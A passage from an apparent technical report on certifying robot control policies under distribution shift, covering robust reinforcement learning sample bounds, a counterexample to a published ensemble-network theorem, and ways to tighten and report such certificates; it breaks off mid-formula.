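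When a certificate combines simulated rollouts with a radius measured in real trials, splitting the error probability evenly between them, as in the earlier calculation, is wasteful if real trials are expensive. An even split of 5% requires 23% more real trials than allotting the full 5% to them. Allotting 4.9% to the real trials and 0.1% to the simulation requires less than 1% more. This loosens the simulated bound only slightly. For 100,000 rollouts with 1% failures, the bound rises from 1.05% at 95% confidence to 1.10% at 99.9%.

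### Samples for step-wise sets

With step-wise sets, the number of samples also depends on the size of the system, because each state the policy can reach needs its own next-state distribution. Most of the theory assumes a finite number of states *S* and actions *A*, and a simulator that can start from any state. Chen, Chi and colleagues note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings of this kind.

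The best-known results concern learning, where an algorithm searches for a policy whose worst-case performance is nearly the best possible. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether this takes more samples than ordinary learning. Their policies collect a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and later rewards count less, so that roughly the next *H* steps matter. The total reward must be within ε of the best possible. Ordinary learning then needs samples in proportion to SAH³/ε². With a total variation radius σ in every state, the number is

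(SAH²/ε²) · min(H, 1/σ)

which is never larger. With a chi-squared radius, their upper bound is SA(1 + σ)H⁴/ε², and they prove that this is the true rate, up to logarithmic factors, when σ is about 1.

Under total variation, the adversary can send the system from any state to the worst state with probability σ, so no state can be much better than another. The difference between the best and the worst total reward is therefore at most about 1/σ, however long the horizon, which is why fewer samples are enough. The adversary's power to do this also lowers the worst-case reward. A chi-squared adversary, by contrast, can multiply the probability of a rare transition many times over, so the algorithm has to estimate transitions that it seldom sees.

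KL sets have a similar problem. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds that depend on the smallest positive transition probability in the simulator. The table applies these results to 1,000 states, 10 actions, a horizon of 100 steps and an error of 1 in a total reward of at most 100. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

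| Set in every state | Samples for learning |
|---|---|
| No radius | 10 billion |
| Total variation 0.1 | 1 billion |
| Chi-squared 1 | 2 trillion |
| KL 1, rarest transition 1 in 1,000 | 3 to 11 trillion |

These radii are far larger than a certificate over 100 steps could tolerate. The delivery robot could tolerate a total variation error of only about 0.0003 per step. For total variation, the extra factor disappears below a radius of about 1/H, which is 0.01 here. Wang and colleagues show that for KL it disappears below both 1/H² and the smallest transition probability. A chi-squared bound they cite from earlier work also reduces to the ordinary rate below 1/H². At realistic radii, robustness therefore adds almost nothing to the number of samples, but the ordinary number is already in the billions.

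At the other extreme, a very large KL radius makes the problem easier. Once the radius reaches ln(1/p), where *p* is the smallest transition probability, the adversary can choose any next state that the simulator can produce. The algorithm then only needs to learn which transitions are possible, which takes about SA/p samples, or 10 million in the example.

A certificate needs the worst-case performance of one given policy, which learning results don't automatically provide. Shi and colleagues bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. If there is only one policy, that shortfall is zero regardless of how well the policy performs. Results that also bound the error of the estimated worst-case value are more useful. They cover a fixed policy that always takes the same action in a given state, because it can be treated as a decision process with one action per state.

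*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a sample complexity result for the long-run average reward under divergence-based sets. The number of samples grows with 1/(pε²), where *p* is the smallest transition probability, and with the square of the time the system takes to forget its starting state. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) establishes the optimal learning rates under total variation sets, but leaves open the case of an agent that has no simulator and must explore the environment itself.

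In *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) evaluate a fixed policy directly and don't need a finite number of states. They build their set of environment models from several simulators, for example one for each plausible wind condition around a drone. In every state, an adversary may choose any permitted mixture of the simulators' next-state distributions. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the policy's value against the current adversary and improving the adversary. It computes the adversary's choice only in the states it visits, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of states.

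The algorithm estimates the worst-case value to within ε from a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. The guarantee holds with high probability, as a certificate requires, whereas some earlier methods for ordinary decision processes controlled only the average error. But in a continuous space the algorithm has to approximate the value function, for example by a weighted sum of chosen features, and its result is accurate only up to the approximation error. A tester would need to find an upper bound on this error and add it to the certificate. Li and colleagues also note that evaluating even a fixed policy is NP-hard for general sets without rectangularity.

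*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) studies learning in constrained decision processes, where the policy must also keep a second quantity, such as accumulated risk, within a safety limit in the worst case. With high probability, the learned policy exceeds that limit by at most ε. For chi-squared sets, the number of samples grows as the fifth power of the number of steps.

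All these counts refer to single simulated steps, which take much less computation than rollouts, but a tester can't collect them on a real robot, for the same reason as with the TurtleBot's gap measurements. Shi and colleagues also give a count for recorded data, replacing the number of state-action pairs with one divided by the rarest pair's share of the data. If the rarest pair is one action in one doorway, recorded once every million steps, the count is the same as for a million state-action pairs, even if the warehouse has far fewer.

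## A worked attempt with an ensemble of neural networks

Inatsu and colleagues' algorithm chooses simulations with a Gaussian process, a type of model that scales poorly beyond about ten uncertain inputs. Dutta and colleagues instead use a small group of neural networks and apply them to simulated robots with up to 47 inputs. Their study covers most of the steps described so far: an ambiguity set, a way to choose rollouts, a performance bound, and a theorem meant to extend that bound to the whole set. But the theorem's proof contains an error, and the experiments are a weak test of the guarantee.

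### Contamination sets

The ambiguity set in the study is a contamination set, which robust statistics uses to model data that are mostly sound but contain occasional gross errors. Every member of the set has the form

(1 − a) · P + a · Q

where P is the nominal distribution, *a* is a fixed share and Q is any distribution at all. For the delivery robot, a share of 0.02 means that 98% of runs take place under the simulator's conditions and the other 2% under conditions that nobody has described. The adversary does best with a Q under which the robot always fails, so

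worst-case failure probability = (1 − a) · p + a

With *p* at 1.69% and *a* at 0.02, this gives 3.7%, and the robot passes the 5% test for any share up to 3.4%. Both figures are close to those for a total variation radius of the same size, because every member of the contamination set lies within total variation distance *a* of the nominal distribution. As with total variation, the set includes conditions that the simulator never draws, and the worst case can't fall below *a*.

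A distribution belongs to the contamination set exactly when it gives every event at least (1 − *a*) times its nominal probability. In the wetter warehouse, the share of dry floors falls from 90% to 70%, so *a* must be at least 22% for the set to include that warehouse's distribution. The worst-case failure rate over the set is then 23%, although the robot would fail in only 2.6% of runs in the wetter warehouse.

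The study uses terms from the theory of imprecise probability, which describes uncertainty with a set of distributions. In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) define the lower probability of an event as the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it. The lower probability of success is therefore one minus the worst-case failure probability.

### Choosing rollouts where the networks disagree

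The system under test is a black box that starts from an initial state, runs under a fixed policy and returns a score, which in the experiments is the average reward per time step. Dutta and colleagues look for a threshold that the score exceeds in at least 95% of runs for every distribution of initial states in the set.

They train three small networks to predict the score from the initial state. The highest of the three predictions is the upper estimate and the lowest is the lower estimate. They call this ensemble an imprecise neural network. The procedure has four steps:

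1. Draw 200 initial states from the whole initial set, run the simulator from each and train the networks on the results.
2. Find the initial state where the upper and lower estimates are furthest apart.
3. Draw 200 more initial states from a box around that point, run the simulator and retrain. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 20 boxes, which brings the total to 4,200 rollouts.
4. Find the smallest value of the lower estimate over the explored regions and subtract a fixed slack. The result is the threshold.

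Sherlock, a verification tool for neural networks, carries out the searches in steps 2 and 4. It encodes a network as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables can take only whole values. This lets it search an entire region instead of sampled points. Solving such a program can take exponentially long in the worst case, but these networks have only two layers of 50 neurons. On a 96-core machine, the search in step 2 took an average of 1.3 seconds for the smallest system and about two minutes for the slowest.

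The networks start from random weights, so they tend to disagree where they have no training data. New rollouts therefore go where the predictions are least reliable. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because three networks trained on the same rollouts can all fail to predict the same jump, such as the one at the door sill. Sherlock searches the networks exhaustively but not the simulator, so it can't find a failure that none of the three predicts.

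### The theorem

The slack depends on the loss function that the networks minimise in training. Luis Oala and colleagues introduced the original version in *Interval Neural Networks* (2020) for a single data distribution. Let *y* be the score from a given initial state, U the upper estimate and L the lower estimate. The loss is

average of max(0, y − U)² + average of max(0, L − y)² + β · (U − L)

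The squared terms penalise scores outside the interval, and the last term penalises a wide interval. The tester chooses β, which sets the balance between them.

Call max(0, y − U) the overshoot. Raising U slightly reduces the first term at a rate of twice the average overshoot and increases the last term at a rate of β. At the minimum these rates are equal, so the average overshoot is β/2. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and has average *m* reaches a value *t* with probability at most *m*/*t*. The score is therefore more than λβ above U with probability at most (β/2)/(λβ), or 1/(2λ). The same argument applies below L, so the widened interval from L − λβ to U + λβ contains the score with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 20, the value in the experiments, this is at least 95%. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty per unit of distance in the Wasserstein bound.)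 A threshold based only on the lower estimate would hold with probability at least 97.5%.

Dutta and colleagues replace each average in the loss with the largest average over a set of distributions. Their theorem gives the same 1 − 1/λ for every distribution in the set. The theorem requires the true distribution to lie in the set and the networks to minimise the loss exactly.

The theorem assumes that the loss is computed from true averages and fully minimized, but the networks learn from 4,200 rollouts and their training may stop short of the minimum. The theorem also gives no confidence level for the 95%, which is the share of runs that should fall inside the interval.

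### The error in the proof

From a set of distributions, the proof picks the one with the largest average *squared* overshoot and sets its average overshoot to β/2. It then treats β/2 as the largest average overshoot in the set. But squaring gives extra weight to rare, large overshoots, so another distribution with frequent small ones can have a smaller average squared overshoot and still have an average overshoot above β/2.

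The following counterexample is new to this report, and a reader can check it by hand. It has one initial state, with β = 0.02 and λ = 20, so the slack is 0.4. The set contains two distributions of the score, A and B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a score of −1 | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of a score of 0 | 44% | 49% |
| Highest score and its probability | 0.401 (6%) | 1 (1%) |
| Average squared overshoot if U = 0 | 0.0096 | 0.0100 |
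| Average overshoot if U = 0 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| Probability of a score above U + 0.4 | 6% | 1% |

B has the larger squared overshoot, so near U = 0 the loss depends only on B. B's average overshoot at U = 0 is exactly β/2, so the optimal upper estimate is 0. The lower estimate is −0.98 under both distributions, and no score falls 0.4 below that. Under A, the score is above the widened interval in 6% of runs, but the theorem allows at most 5% for both sides together. Reversing the sign of every score produces the same failure below the lower estimate, the side that the performance threshold uses.

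Dutta and colleagues state that finite sets satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the pair A and B qualifies. Adding every mixture of A and B to the set doesn't help, because no mixture has a larger average squared overshoot than B.

The violation can be much worse with a smaller β. At β = 0.001, the value in the main experiments, the slack is 0.02. Let A give a score of −1 in 50% of runs, 0 in 1% and 0.0201 in 49%, and let B give −1 in 50%, 0 in 49.875% and 0.4 in 0.125%. The optimal upper estimate is again 0, and A's score is above the widened interval in 49% of runs.

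The error does no harm in one special case. If the simulator's distribution of scores from each initial state is correct, only the distribution of initial states is uncertain, as in the study's contamination set. If the networks also minimised the loss separately at every initial state, the average overshoot would be at most β/2 at each one, so the 95% would hold for any distribution of initial states. Three small networks are unlikely to fit this well. When the fit is better at some states than others, the initial distribution with the largest total loss may not be the one with the largest overshoot, and the proof fails for the same reason.

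A tester can get a valid bound by applying Markov's inequality to the squared overshoot. Let V be the largest average squared overshoot of any member of the set. For every member, the probability that the score exceeds U by at least *s* is at most V/s². In the first example, V is 0.0100 and the slack *s* is 0.4, so the bound is 6.25%, just above A's 6%. To limit the misses on each side to 2.5%, the slack must be √(V/0.025), which is 0.63 in the first example and 0.089 in the second. This bound holds even if training stopped short of the minimum, but the tester still needs an upper limit on V from fresh rollouts.

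The theorem appears to have no published correction or reply. Chau and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the study, cite it as an application of imprecise probability to active learning.

*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) presents a method that needs neither sampling nor this loss. The method describes each input of a network by ranges of values, with a minimum and maximum probability for each range. For example, a friction between 0.3 and 0.4 might have a probability between 10% and 20%. The description also includes limits on how strongly the inputs depend on each other. The method carries this description through the network layer by layer and returns lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe output, which hold for every input distribution that fits the description.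 Applied to one of the ensemble's networks, it could bound how often that network predicts a low score. The tester would still have to measure how far the predictions are from the simulator.

### Which distributions the set contains

In most methods the tester chooses a nominal distribution that resembles the real environment, but Dutta and colleagues derive theirs from the search. It is a mixture of uniform distributions over the explored regions, which are the whole initial set and the boxes from step 3. They specify neither the mixture weights nor the share *a* in the experiments, so a reader can't tell how large a shift the result covers. They count it as an advantage that the tester doesn't need to know the size of the shift in advance, but their theorem does need the set to be specified, because its loss is a maximum over that set.

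They also state that the set includes their test distribution, which is uniform over the whole initial set. Under the membership rule for a contamination set, whether it does depends on the missing weights. They describe a box as half as wide as the full range, so in the two tasks with 47 inputs it fills one part in 2⁴⁷, or about one in 140 trillion, of the initial set. Each box supplied 200 of the 4,200 training rollouts, or nearly 5%. If a box has the same weight in the mixture, a start in that box is trillions of times less likely under the uniform distribution than under the nominal one. The uniform distribution then belongs to the set only if *a* is practically 1, in which case the set contains almost every distribution. If the boxes have negligible weight, the uniform distribution belongs to the set, but the nominal distribution is also practically uniform and the search has had no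 effect on the set.

### Results on ten simulated robots

Dutta and colleagues ran experiments on ten standard tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, with between 4 and 47 inputs. For each task, they trained a policy by reinforcement learning, computed the threshold and compared it with 20,000 new rollouts from uniformly drawn initial states. They did this for three values of β, and in all 30 cases more than 99% of the rollouts scored above the threshold, against a target of 95%.

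For Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, the threshold varied a lot with β. It was 4.0 at β = 0.0001, 9.1 at 0.001 and 8.7 at 0.01, and at least 99.8% of rollouts exceeded it each time. An operator who chose the smallest β would have certified less than half of the performance the policy was shown to reach. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the thresholds were between 1.40 and 1.46.

A second experiment compares the widened intervals with conformal prediction, which widens a single model's predictions by a high percentile of its errors on separate rollouts, much as Hashemi and colleagues widened their flowpipes. The robust form uses a higher percentile to cover an f-divergence set. The next table shows the average interval width in reward units, with the share of new scores inside the intervals in brackets. Here β is 0.001, and the test states are again uniform over the initial set.

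| Task | Inputs | Conformal | Robust conformal, radius 0.02 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 4 | 0.0012 (100%) | 0.0012 (97%) | 0.042 (100%) |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 6 | 0.0067 (94%) | 0.0079 (99%) | 0.051 (100%) |
| Reacher | 8 | 0.033 (91%) | 0.036 (97%) | 0.085 (100%) |
| Swimmer | 10 | 0.0028 (92%) | 0.0036 (95%) | 0.050 (100%) |
| Hopper | 12 | 2.9 (97%) | 3.3 (98%) | 2.5 (100%) |
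| Half-Cheetah | 18 | 0.49 (93%) | 0.54 (96%) | 1.9 (100%) |
| Walker2d | 18 | 5.2 (94%) | 5.6 (96%) | 5.2 (99%) |
| Ant | 29 | 3.2 (94%) | 4.1 (97%) | 4.3 (100%) |
| Humanoid | 47 | 2.7 (98%) | 3.0 (97%) | 2.8 (99%) |
| Humanoid-Standup | 47 | 143 (95%) | 178 (98%) | 305 (99%) |

At this radius, robust conformal prediction reached 95% coverage on every task. Its intervals were narrower than the ensemble's on seven of the ten tasks, and the ensemble's were narrower on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. One possible reason is that the ensemble's intervals can widen only where the score is hard to predict, while a basic conformal interval has the same width everywhere. The ensemble's coverage was also higher than required. Raising the radius of the robust conformal method to 0.04 raises its coverage to 98% or 99%, and the ensemble's intervals are then narrower on Ant as well.

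On Inverted Pendulum the ensemble's interval is about 35 times as wide as the conformal one, and nearly all of that width is slack. The slack is 20 × 0.001 on each side, so every interval is at least 0.04 wide, while the networks' predictions differ by only about 0.002. This affects all four tasks with the narrowest conformal intervals, because the slack is a fixed number of reward units and does not scale with the scores.

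Reducing β doesn't solve the problem. At β = 0.01 the slack alone adds 0.4 to the width. At β = 0.0001 it adds only 0.004, but the average interval grows to 0.62 for Inverted Pendulum and to 3.6 for Inverted Double Pendulum, the latter about 500 times the conformal width. This is probably because a small β hardly penalises disagreement between the networks. Dutta and colleagues observe that conservatism doesn't vary monotonically with β and leave the best choice of β to future work. A tester who tries several values and keeps the narrowest interval needs fresh rollouts to check it, as when choosing the best of several policies.

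These experiments are also a weak test of robustness to distribution shift, because the shift had no visible effect on ordinary conformal prediction, which has no protection against it. Averaged over the ten tasks, that method covered 94.8% of scores on the table's shifted test states and 94.7% in a separate comparison where the test states came from the training distribution. The ensemble's higher coverage therefore can't show that its protection works. A stronger test would look for the initial states where the scores fall furthest below the lower estimates and move a share *a* of the probability there.

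The 20,000 test rollouts support a certificate that doesn't depend on the theorem or the networks being right. The lowest coverage in the first experiment was 99.1%, for Humanoid at β = 0.01, so about 180 rollouts fell below the threshold. By the exact binomial bound, at most 1.0% of runs from uniformly drawn states fall below it, with 95% confidence. The formula for contamination sets then shows that at least 95% of runs exceed the threshold for any contamination share up to 4.0%. Both the nominal distribution and the share are explicit in this certificate.

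A smaller share would have needed far fewer rollouts. With *a* = 0.02, a tester needs 97 fresh rollouts that all exceed the threshold. For this kind of certificate, the ensemble and Sherlock only propose a threshold to test. The networks are also useful after deployment, because a monitor can evaluate them quickly for each new initial state and flag the ones with a low predicted score, which isn't possible with a single threshold for the whole initial set.

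## Checking how loose the certificate is, tightening it and reporting it

In the MuJoCo experiments of Dutta and colleagues, more than 99% of runs beat a threshold that only 95% had to beat. A method that cautious can reject a sound policy. A certificate's conservatism is the gap between the certified worst case and the failure probability in the real environment. The tester can't measure the whole gap before deployment because the real failure probability is unknown, but can find out which parts of the method contribute most to it. Each part has its own remedy.

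### Separating sampling error from model error

The delivery robot failed in 10 of 1,000 rollouts, and its certified worst-case failure rate at a KL radius of 0.01 is 3.8%. To see how much of that rate comes from the allowance for sampling error, the tester repeats the calculation without it.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Observed failure rate in simulation | 1.0% |
| Worst case if 1.0% were exactly right for the simulator | 2.7% |
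| Worst case from the 95% upper bound of 1.7% | 3.8% |

The ambiguity set adds 1.7 percentage points to the observed rate, and sampling error adds another 1.1. A better formula can't do much to reduce the sampling error, because the exact binomial bound is already the tightest that Vincent and colleagues could use without randomising the procedure. More rollouts would reduce it. With 4,000 rollouts and the same 1% failing, the certificate drops to 3.2%. Halving the radius of the ambiguity set instead lowers it to 3.1%.

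Varying the radius shows how much each part of the allowance costs.

| KL radius | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified worst case | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 4.8% |

A quarter of the radius produces about half of the increase in the worst case, so even a small radius raises it considerably. A tester therefore gains little by justifying a radius of 0.008 instead of 0.01, which lowers the worst case only to 3.6%.

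The choice of distance can matter more than the size of the radius. Suppose a sensor error is drawn once per run, and the tester worries only that its standard deviation is 10% larger than in the simulator. Each set in the next table has the smallest radius that includes this change, and each worst case starts from the same 1.7%.

| Distance | Radius that covers the noisier sensor | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
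| Total variation | 0.046 | 6.3% |
| Hellinger | 0.048 | 3.9% |
| KL | 0.0097 | 3.8% |
| Chi-squared | 0.023 | 3.6% |

The robot fails the 5% test under total variation and passes under the other three, although the physical change is the same. The tester may report the lowest of the four bounds, because all of them hold if the real environment lies in all the sets. A single 95% statement about the simulator supports all four, but if each radius comes from its own measurements, the error probabilities of those measurements add up.

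### Looking at the worst distribution

A worst case is too pessimistic if no real environment could produce it, so the tester should look at the distribution that gives it. This is easy for the robot's KL set, because the adversary multiplies the probability of every failing condition by the same factor, which is 2.7 if sampling error is ignored. In the earlier wet-floor example, 100 of the 1,000 rollouts had wet floors, and 8 of the 10 failures occurred there. Under the worst distribution, the share of wet floors rises only from 10% to 11%, but the robot's failure rate on them rises from 8% to 19%, because the adversary puts more weight on the wet floors where this robot slips. The worst case is realistic if something like a new cleaning product could have that effect, and the certificate is loose if nothing could.

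Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test result. The order itself is predictive of disease. If testing habits may change without limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. In a similar example, the worst case is the same even when the adversary may only choose the worst 20% of cases within each group of patients, so a limit that sounds moderate doesn't guarantee a plausible worst case.

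For a step-wise set, the solver can output the worst transition probabilities as well as the value. Grand-Clément explains that evaluating a fixed policy is a decision process in which the adversary makes the decisions, and that under s-rectangularity one choice of transition probabilities is worst for every starting state. The tester can load these probabilities into the simulator and watch rollouts. In the earlier example of the ramp and the doorway, the rollouts would show a parcel that is heavy in one place and light in the other.

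An implausible worst case doesn't prove that the certificate is loose, because a realistic transition model in the set may give the same value. To check, the tester has to forbid the implausible behaviour and recompute the worst case. The amount by which it improves is the looseness that this behaviour caused.

*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar oddity in stock control. If the adversary can react to each action separately, it sets demand low after a large order and high after a small one. An s-rectangular set prevents this unless the tester is certifying a policy that always orders the same amount at a given stock level. The adversary can then work out the order from the stock, so the tester has to tie demand together across stock levels.

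To test for compounding over time, the tester computes the certificate for 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps and plots it beside the simulated failure rate. If the certified value keeps climbing steadily while the simulated rate levels off after an initial rise, most of the increase comes from allowing the adversary a new error at every step.

### Rehearsing with a known truth

A tester can also test the whole procedure on a second simulator that stands in for reality. The tester changes something in it, such as the share of wet floors, runs it often enough to know its failure probability almost exactly, and measures its distance from the original simulator. The certificate, computed from the original simulator with that distance as the radius, should then cover the second simulator's failure probability in at least 95% of repeated batches. The average gap between the certificate and that probability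 shows how conservative the certificate is for that shift.

For a warehouse with 30% wet floors, the true failure rate is 2.6%, while the KL certificate with an exactly correct radius is 10%, before any allowance for sampling. More than 7 points of conservatism come from the shape of the set, so neither more rollouts nor a better measurement of the radius would remove them. Hashemi and colleagues found the same with their oscillator, where coverage fell by less than 4 points although the set allowed for a drop of 22.5.

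The rehearsal's results have to include both coverage and width. Chen and Weng compared interval methods on synthetic distributions with known averages. The classical t-test sometimes gave the narrowest interval, so a tester who looked only at width would have preferred it in those cases. But it assumes normally distributed data and didn't always reach the promised coverage.

A single rehearsal can make the certificate look looser or more reliable than it is. A worst-case bound is loose for most shifts because only the worst one reaches it, so the tester should include some shifts chosen to hurt the policy. If the certificate is far above the true value for all of these, the set is probably too large. The same engineers also usually build both simulators, so anything they forgot is missing from both.

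### Restricting the shift to what is uncertain

The most effective way to tighten a certificate is usually to name the quantities that may change and hold the rest fixed. Suppose the operator of the warehouse can promise that at most 30% of floors will be wet, and the tester trusts the simulator for each kind of floor. The robot failed in 8 of 100 wet rollouts and 2 of 900 dry ones. With the error probability split evenly, its failure rate is at most 15.2% on wet floors and 0.8% on dry ones, so the certified worst case is

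0.3 · 15.2% + 0.7 · 0.8% = 5.1%

The robot narrowly fails to meet the limit, this time because of sampling error, since 100 wet rollouts are too few. If the tester instead runs 500 rollouts on each kind of floor and sees 40 failures on wet floors and 1 on dry floors, the bound falls to 4.0%. That is about one percentage point below the limit, which leaves room for a total variation radius of 0.01 to cover conditions the tester left out.

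Thams and colleagues generalize this approach. The tester chooses which mechanisms may change, for example how often doctors order a test for a patient of a given age and health. A few parameters shift each mechanism, and the tester limits their size. For a yes/no quantity, the shift is added to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. For example, raising the share of wet floors from 10% to 30% is a shift of 1.35.

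Nothing else needs a model, which helps when the remaining data are images. But the worst parameters are hard to find in general. Thams and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic approximation that is accurate for small shifts and bound its error, which a certificate would have to include.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) requires less input from the user, who lists which variables keep a fixed distribution and which may shift, and gives a proportion, such as 50%. At 50%, the method finds the half of the population with the worst average loss while keeping the distribution of the fixed variables unchanged. This amounts to a bounded-ratio set with *B* = 2, applied only to the variables that may shift.

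The certificate can be wrong if something outside the list changes. If the warehouse switches to a cleaning product that makes the robot fail on 20% of wet floors, its overall failure rate when 30% of floors are wet is 6.2%, not the certified 4.0%. Simulated rollouts would not reveal this. The list also has to follow cause and effect. Thams and colleagues point out that changing how often sick people get tests while ignoring age also changes the patients' ages in the calculation, which no testing policy could do.

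### Assuming independence or a shape

Assuming independence can make the worst case much smaller. Suppose a robot fails exactly when the floor is slick and the parcel is heavy, and each condition occurs independently in 10% of simulated runs. The robot then fails in 1% of runs. If each condition could be twice as common in reality, the worst-case failure rate is 4% as long as the two remain independent. Without that assumption, every slick floor could coincide with a heavy parcel, and the worst case is 20%.

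This robot meets a 5% limit on its failure rate only if the correlation between slick floors and heavy parcels is below about 0.06. Even if the measured correlation were zero, the tester would need about 700 joint observations of floors and parcels to rule out a correlation above 0.06 at 95% confidence. A wet season that also brings heavy parcels could easily produce a correlation of 0.2, which would raise the failure rate to 7.2%.

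The single-peak assumption, which more than halved the robot's moment-based worst case, is just as hard to check, because the collisions that would form a second peak may be missing from the real data.

### Moving the set from the steps to the environment

Giving each transition its own uncertainty set lets the adversary combine errors that never occur together, so a tester can often get a tighter certificate by describing whole environments instead. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) do this in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* for systems such as a drone whose transition probabilities depend on the wind. They assume that each day's conditions are drawn independently from an unknown distribution and that the tester can record flights on many days.

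Within each sampled environment, their method uses the recorded flights to put an interval around every transition probability. A robust recursion over these intervals gives a lower bound on the policy's performance in that environment. They then take the lowest of these bounds and put an upper limit on the risk, which is the probability that the policy's performance in a new environment falls below that bound. The adversary still acts on single transitions, but only within intervals that shrink as more flights are recorded, and it can't combine winds from different days.

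The experiments used 300 verification environments, with up to a million trajectories in each, and a 99% confidence level. These are the results for three of the benchmarks, where a higher success probability is better.

| System | Lowest true success probability | Certified | Certified risk | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.7110 | 0.7100 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.5949 | 0.5900 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
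| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.7854 | 0.7767 | 2.7% | 0.4% |

The certified performance is nearly exact, but the risk bound is about seven to nine times the estimated risk. Most of that gap is sampling error. If 300 sampled environments and a new one are ranked by the policy's performance, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 301 ranks, so it comes last about 0.3% of the time on average. With 300 environments, a tester can't certify a risk below 1.5% at 99% confidence, even if they know the performance in each one exactly. Schnitzer and colleagues also allow for a few of the 300 lower bounds being wrong, which accounts for the rest of the gap.

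An operator with a single failure limit has to combine the certified success rate with the share of warehouses where it may not hold. If the delivery robot succeeds at least 98% of the time in all but 2.7% of warehouses, its overall failure rate is at most 2.7% + 0.973 · 2%, or about 4.6%.

The user can also drop the worst few environments to get a higher performance guarantee, but this increases the risk. Dropping 5 of the 300 raises the risk bound to 5.2%, and dropping 10 raises it to 7.5%. The policy still did badly in the dropped environments, so a report should describe them.

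Knowing the structure narrows the intervals further. If two transitions depend on the same parameter in the same way, Schnitzer and colleagues pool their counts, and if they know a transition's probability exactly, they use that value instead of an interval. Pooling 100 transitions makes the interval about ten times narrower. But if the robot slips 1% of the time on the ramp and 3% in the doorway, pooling the two gives an interval around 2% that, with enough data, excludes both true values. Schnitzer and colleagues build the intervals with a Wilson formula that includes a correction for small samples. The formula uses a normal approximation, so a tester who needs a strict guarantee should use the exact binomial interval.

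*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) keeps the step-wise set but links the steps through shared factors. The factors are a few distributions, every next-state distribution is a known mixture of them, and the adversary can change only the factors. Making one factor worse therefore affects every state that uses it, and an iterative algorithm still finds the worst case for a fixed policy. The mixing weights have to be right, and the structure is less suited to systems that need many factors. A robot that can end up in a thousand different places, depending on where it starts, needs about a thousand factors.

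### Using real trials without a radius

If a company can test its robot in the real warehouse and has only one policy and one requirement to certify, using the trials directly gives a tighter certificate than using them to set a worst-case radius. As the earlier calculation showed, 100 real trials without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 3%, whereas a radius based on the same trials adds at least 12 percentage points to the simulated bound. Three recent methods combine real runs with simulation and need no radius.

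Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present SureSim, which uses real trials to correct the simulator's bias. The tester draws many environments from the distribution in which the robot will work, simulates the policy in all of them, and picks a few at random for real trials. The estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials

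If the simulator overestimates the policy's performance by 10 points, the paired differences average −10 points, and adding that average to the simulated estimate cancels the error. An algorithm for averages of bounded values then gives a confidence interval that is valid at any sample size.

The method helps only if the paired differences vary less than the real scores do. When simulated and real scores have equal spread, this requires a correlation above 0.5. For example, the delivery robot's real failure rate can't exceed its simulated failure rate plus the probability that it fails in reality after passing in simulation. Suppose the robot fails in 1% of both simulated and real runs, and 100,000 simulated rollouts have bounded the simulated rate at 1.1%, which leaves 3.9 points for unpredicted failures. If the simulator predicts every real failure, 76 paired trials are enough to certify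 the robot. If the simulated failures are unrelated to the real ones, the tester needs about 230 paired trials for a 90% chance of passing, more than the 153 needed without simulation.

Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm on picking up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. Adding 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the 90% interval for its average score from 0.187 to 0.16 and saved over 25% of hardware trials compared with real trials alone. For a general-purpose robot model with a correlation of 0.59 and over 2,100 extra simulations, the saving was over 20%. In a third test, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation didn't help.

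Extra simulations also eventually stop helping. When Badithela and colleagues resampled their simulated objects up to 50,000 times, the interval shrank only to the width that the 60 paired differences allowed.

The guarantee requires the paired and extra environments to come from the same distribution. No large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so in the experiments the extra objects came from an online collection, filtered to resemble the real ones. The two distributions therefore match only approximately. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a benchmark for fine manipulation, uses a version of the same procedure that computes separate intervals for the correction and the simulated average and adds them.

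Chen and Weng object that pairing is often impractical, since someone has to recreate each real scene in the simulator. In their own method the simulators only suggest bets. For every candidate value *m* of the real failure probability, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against *m*. Before each real trial the gambler fixes a stake λ, and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, multiplies the wealth by

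1 + λ · (y − m)

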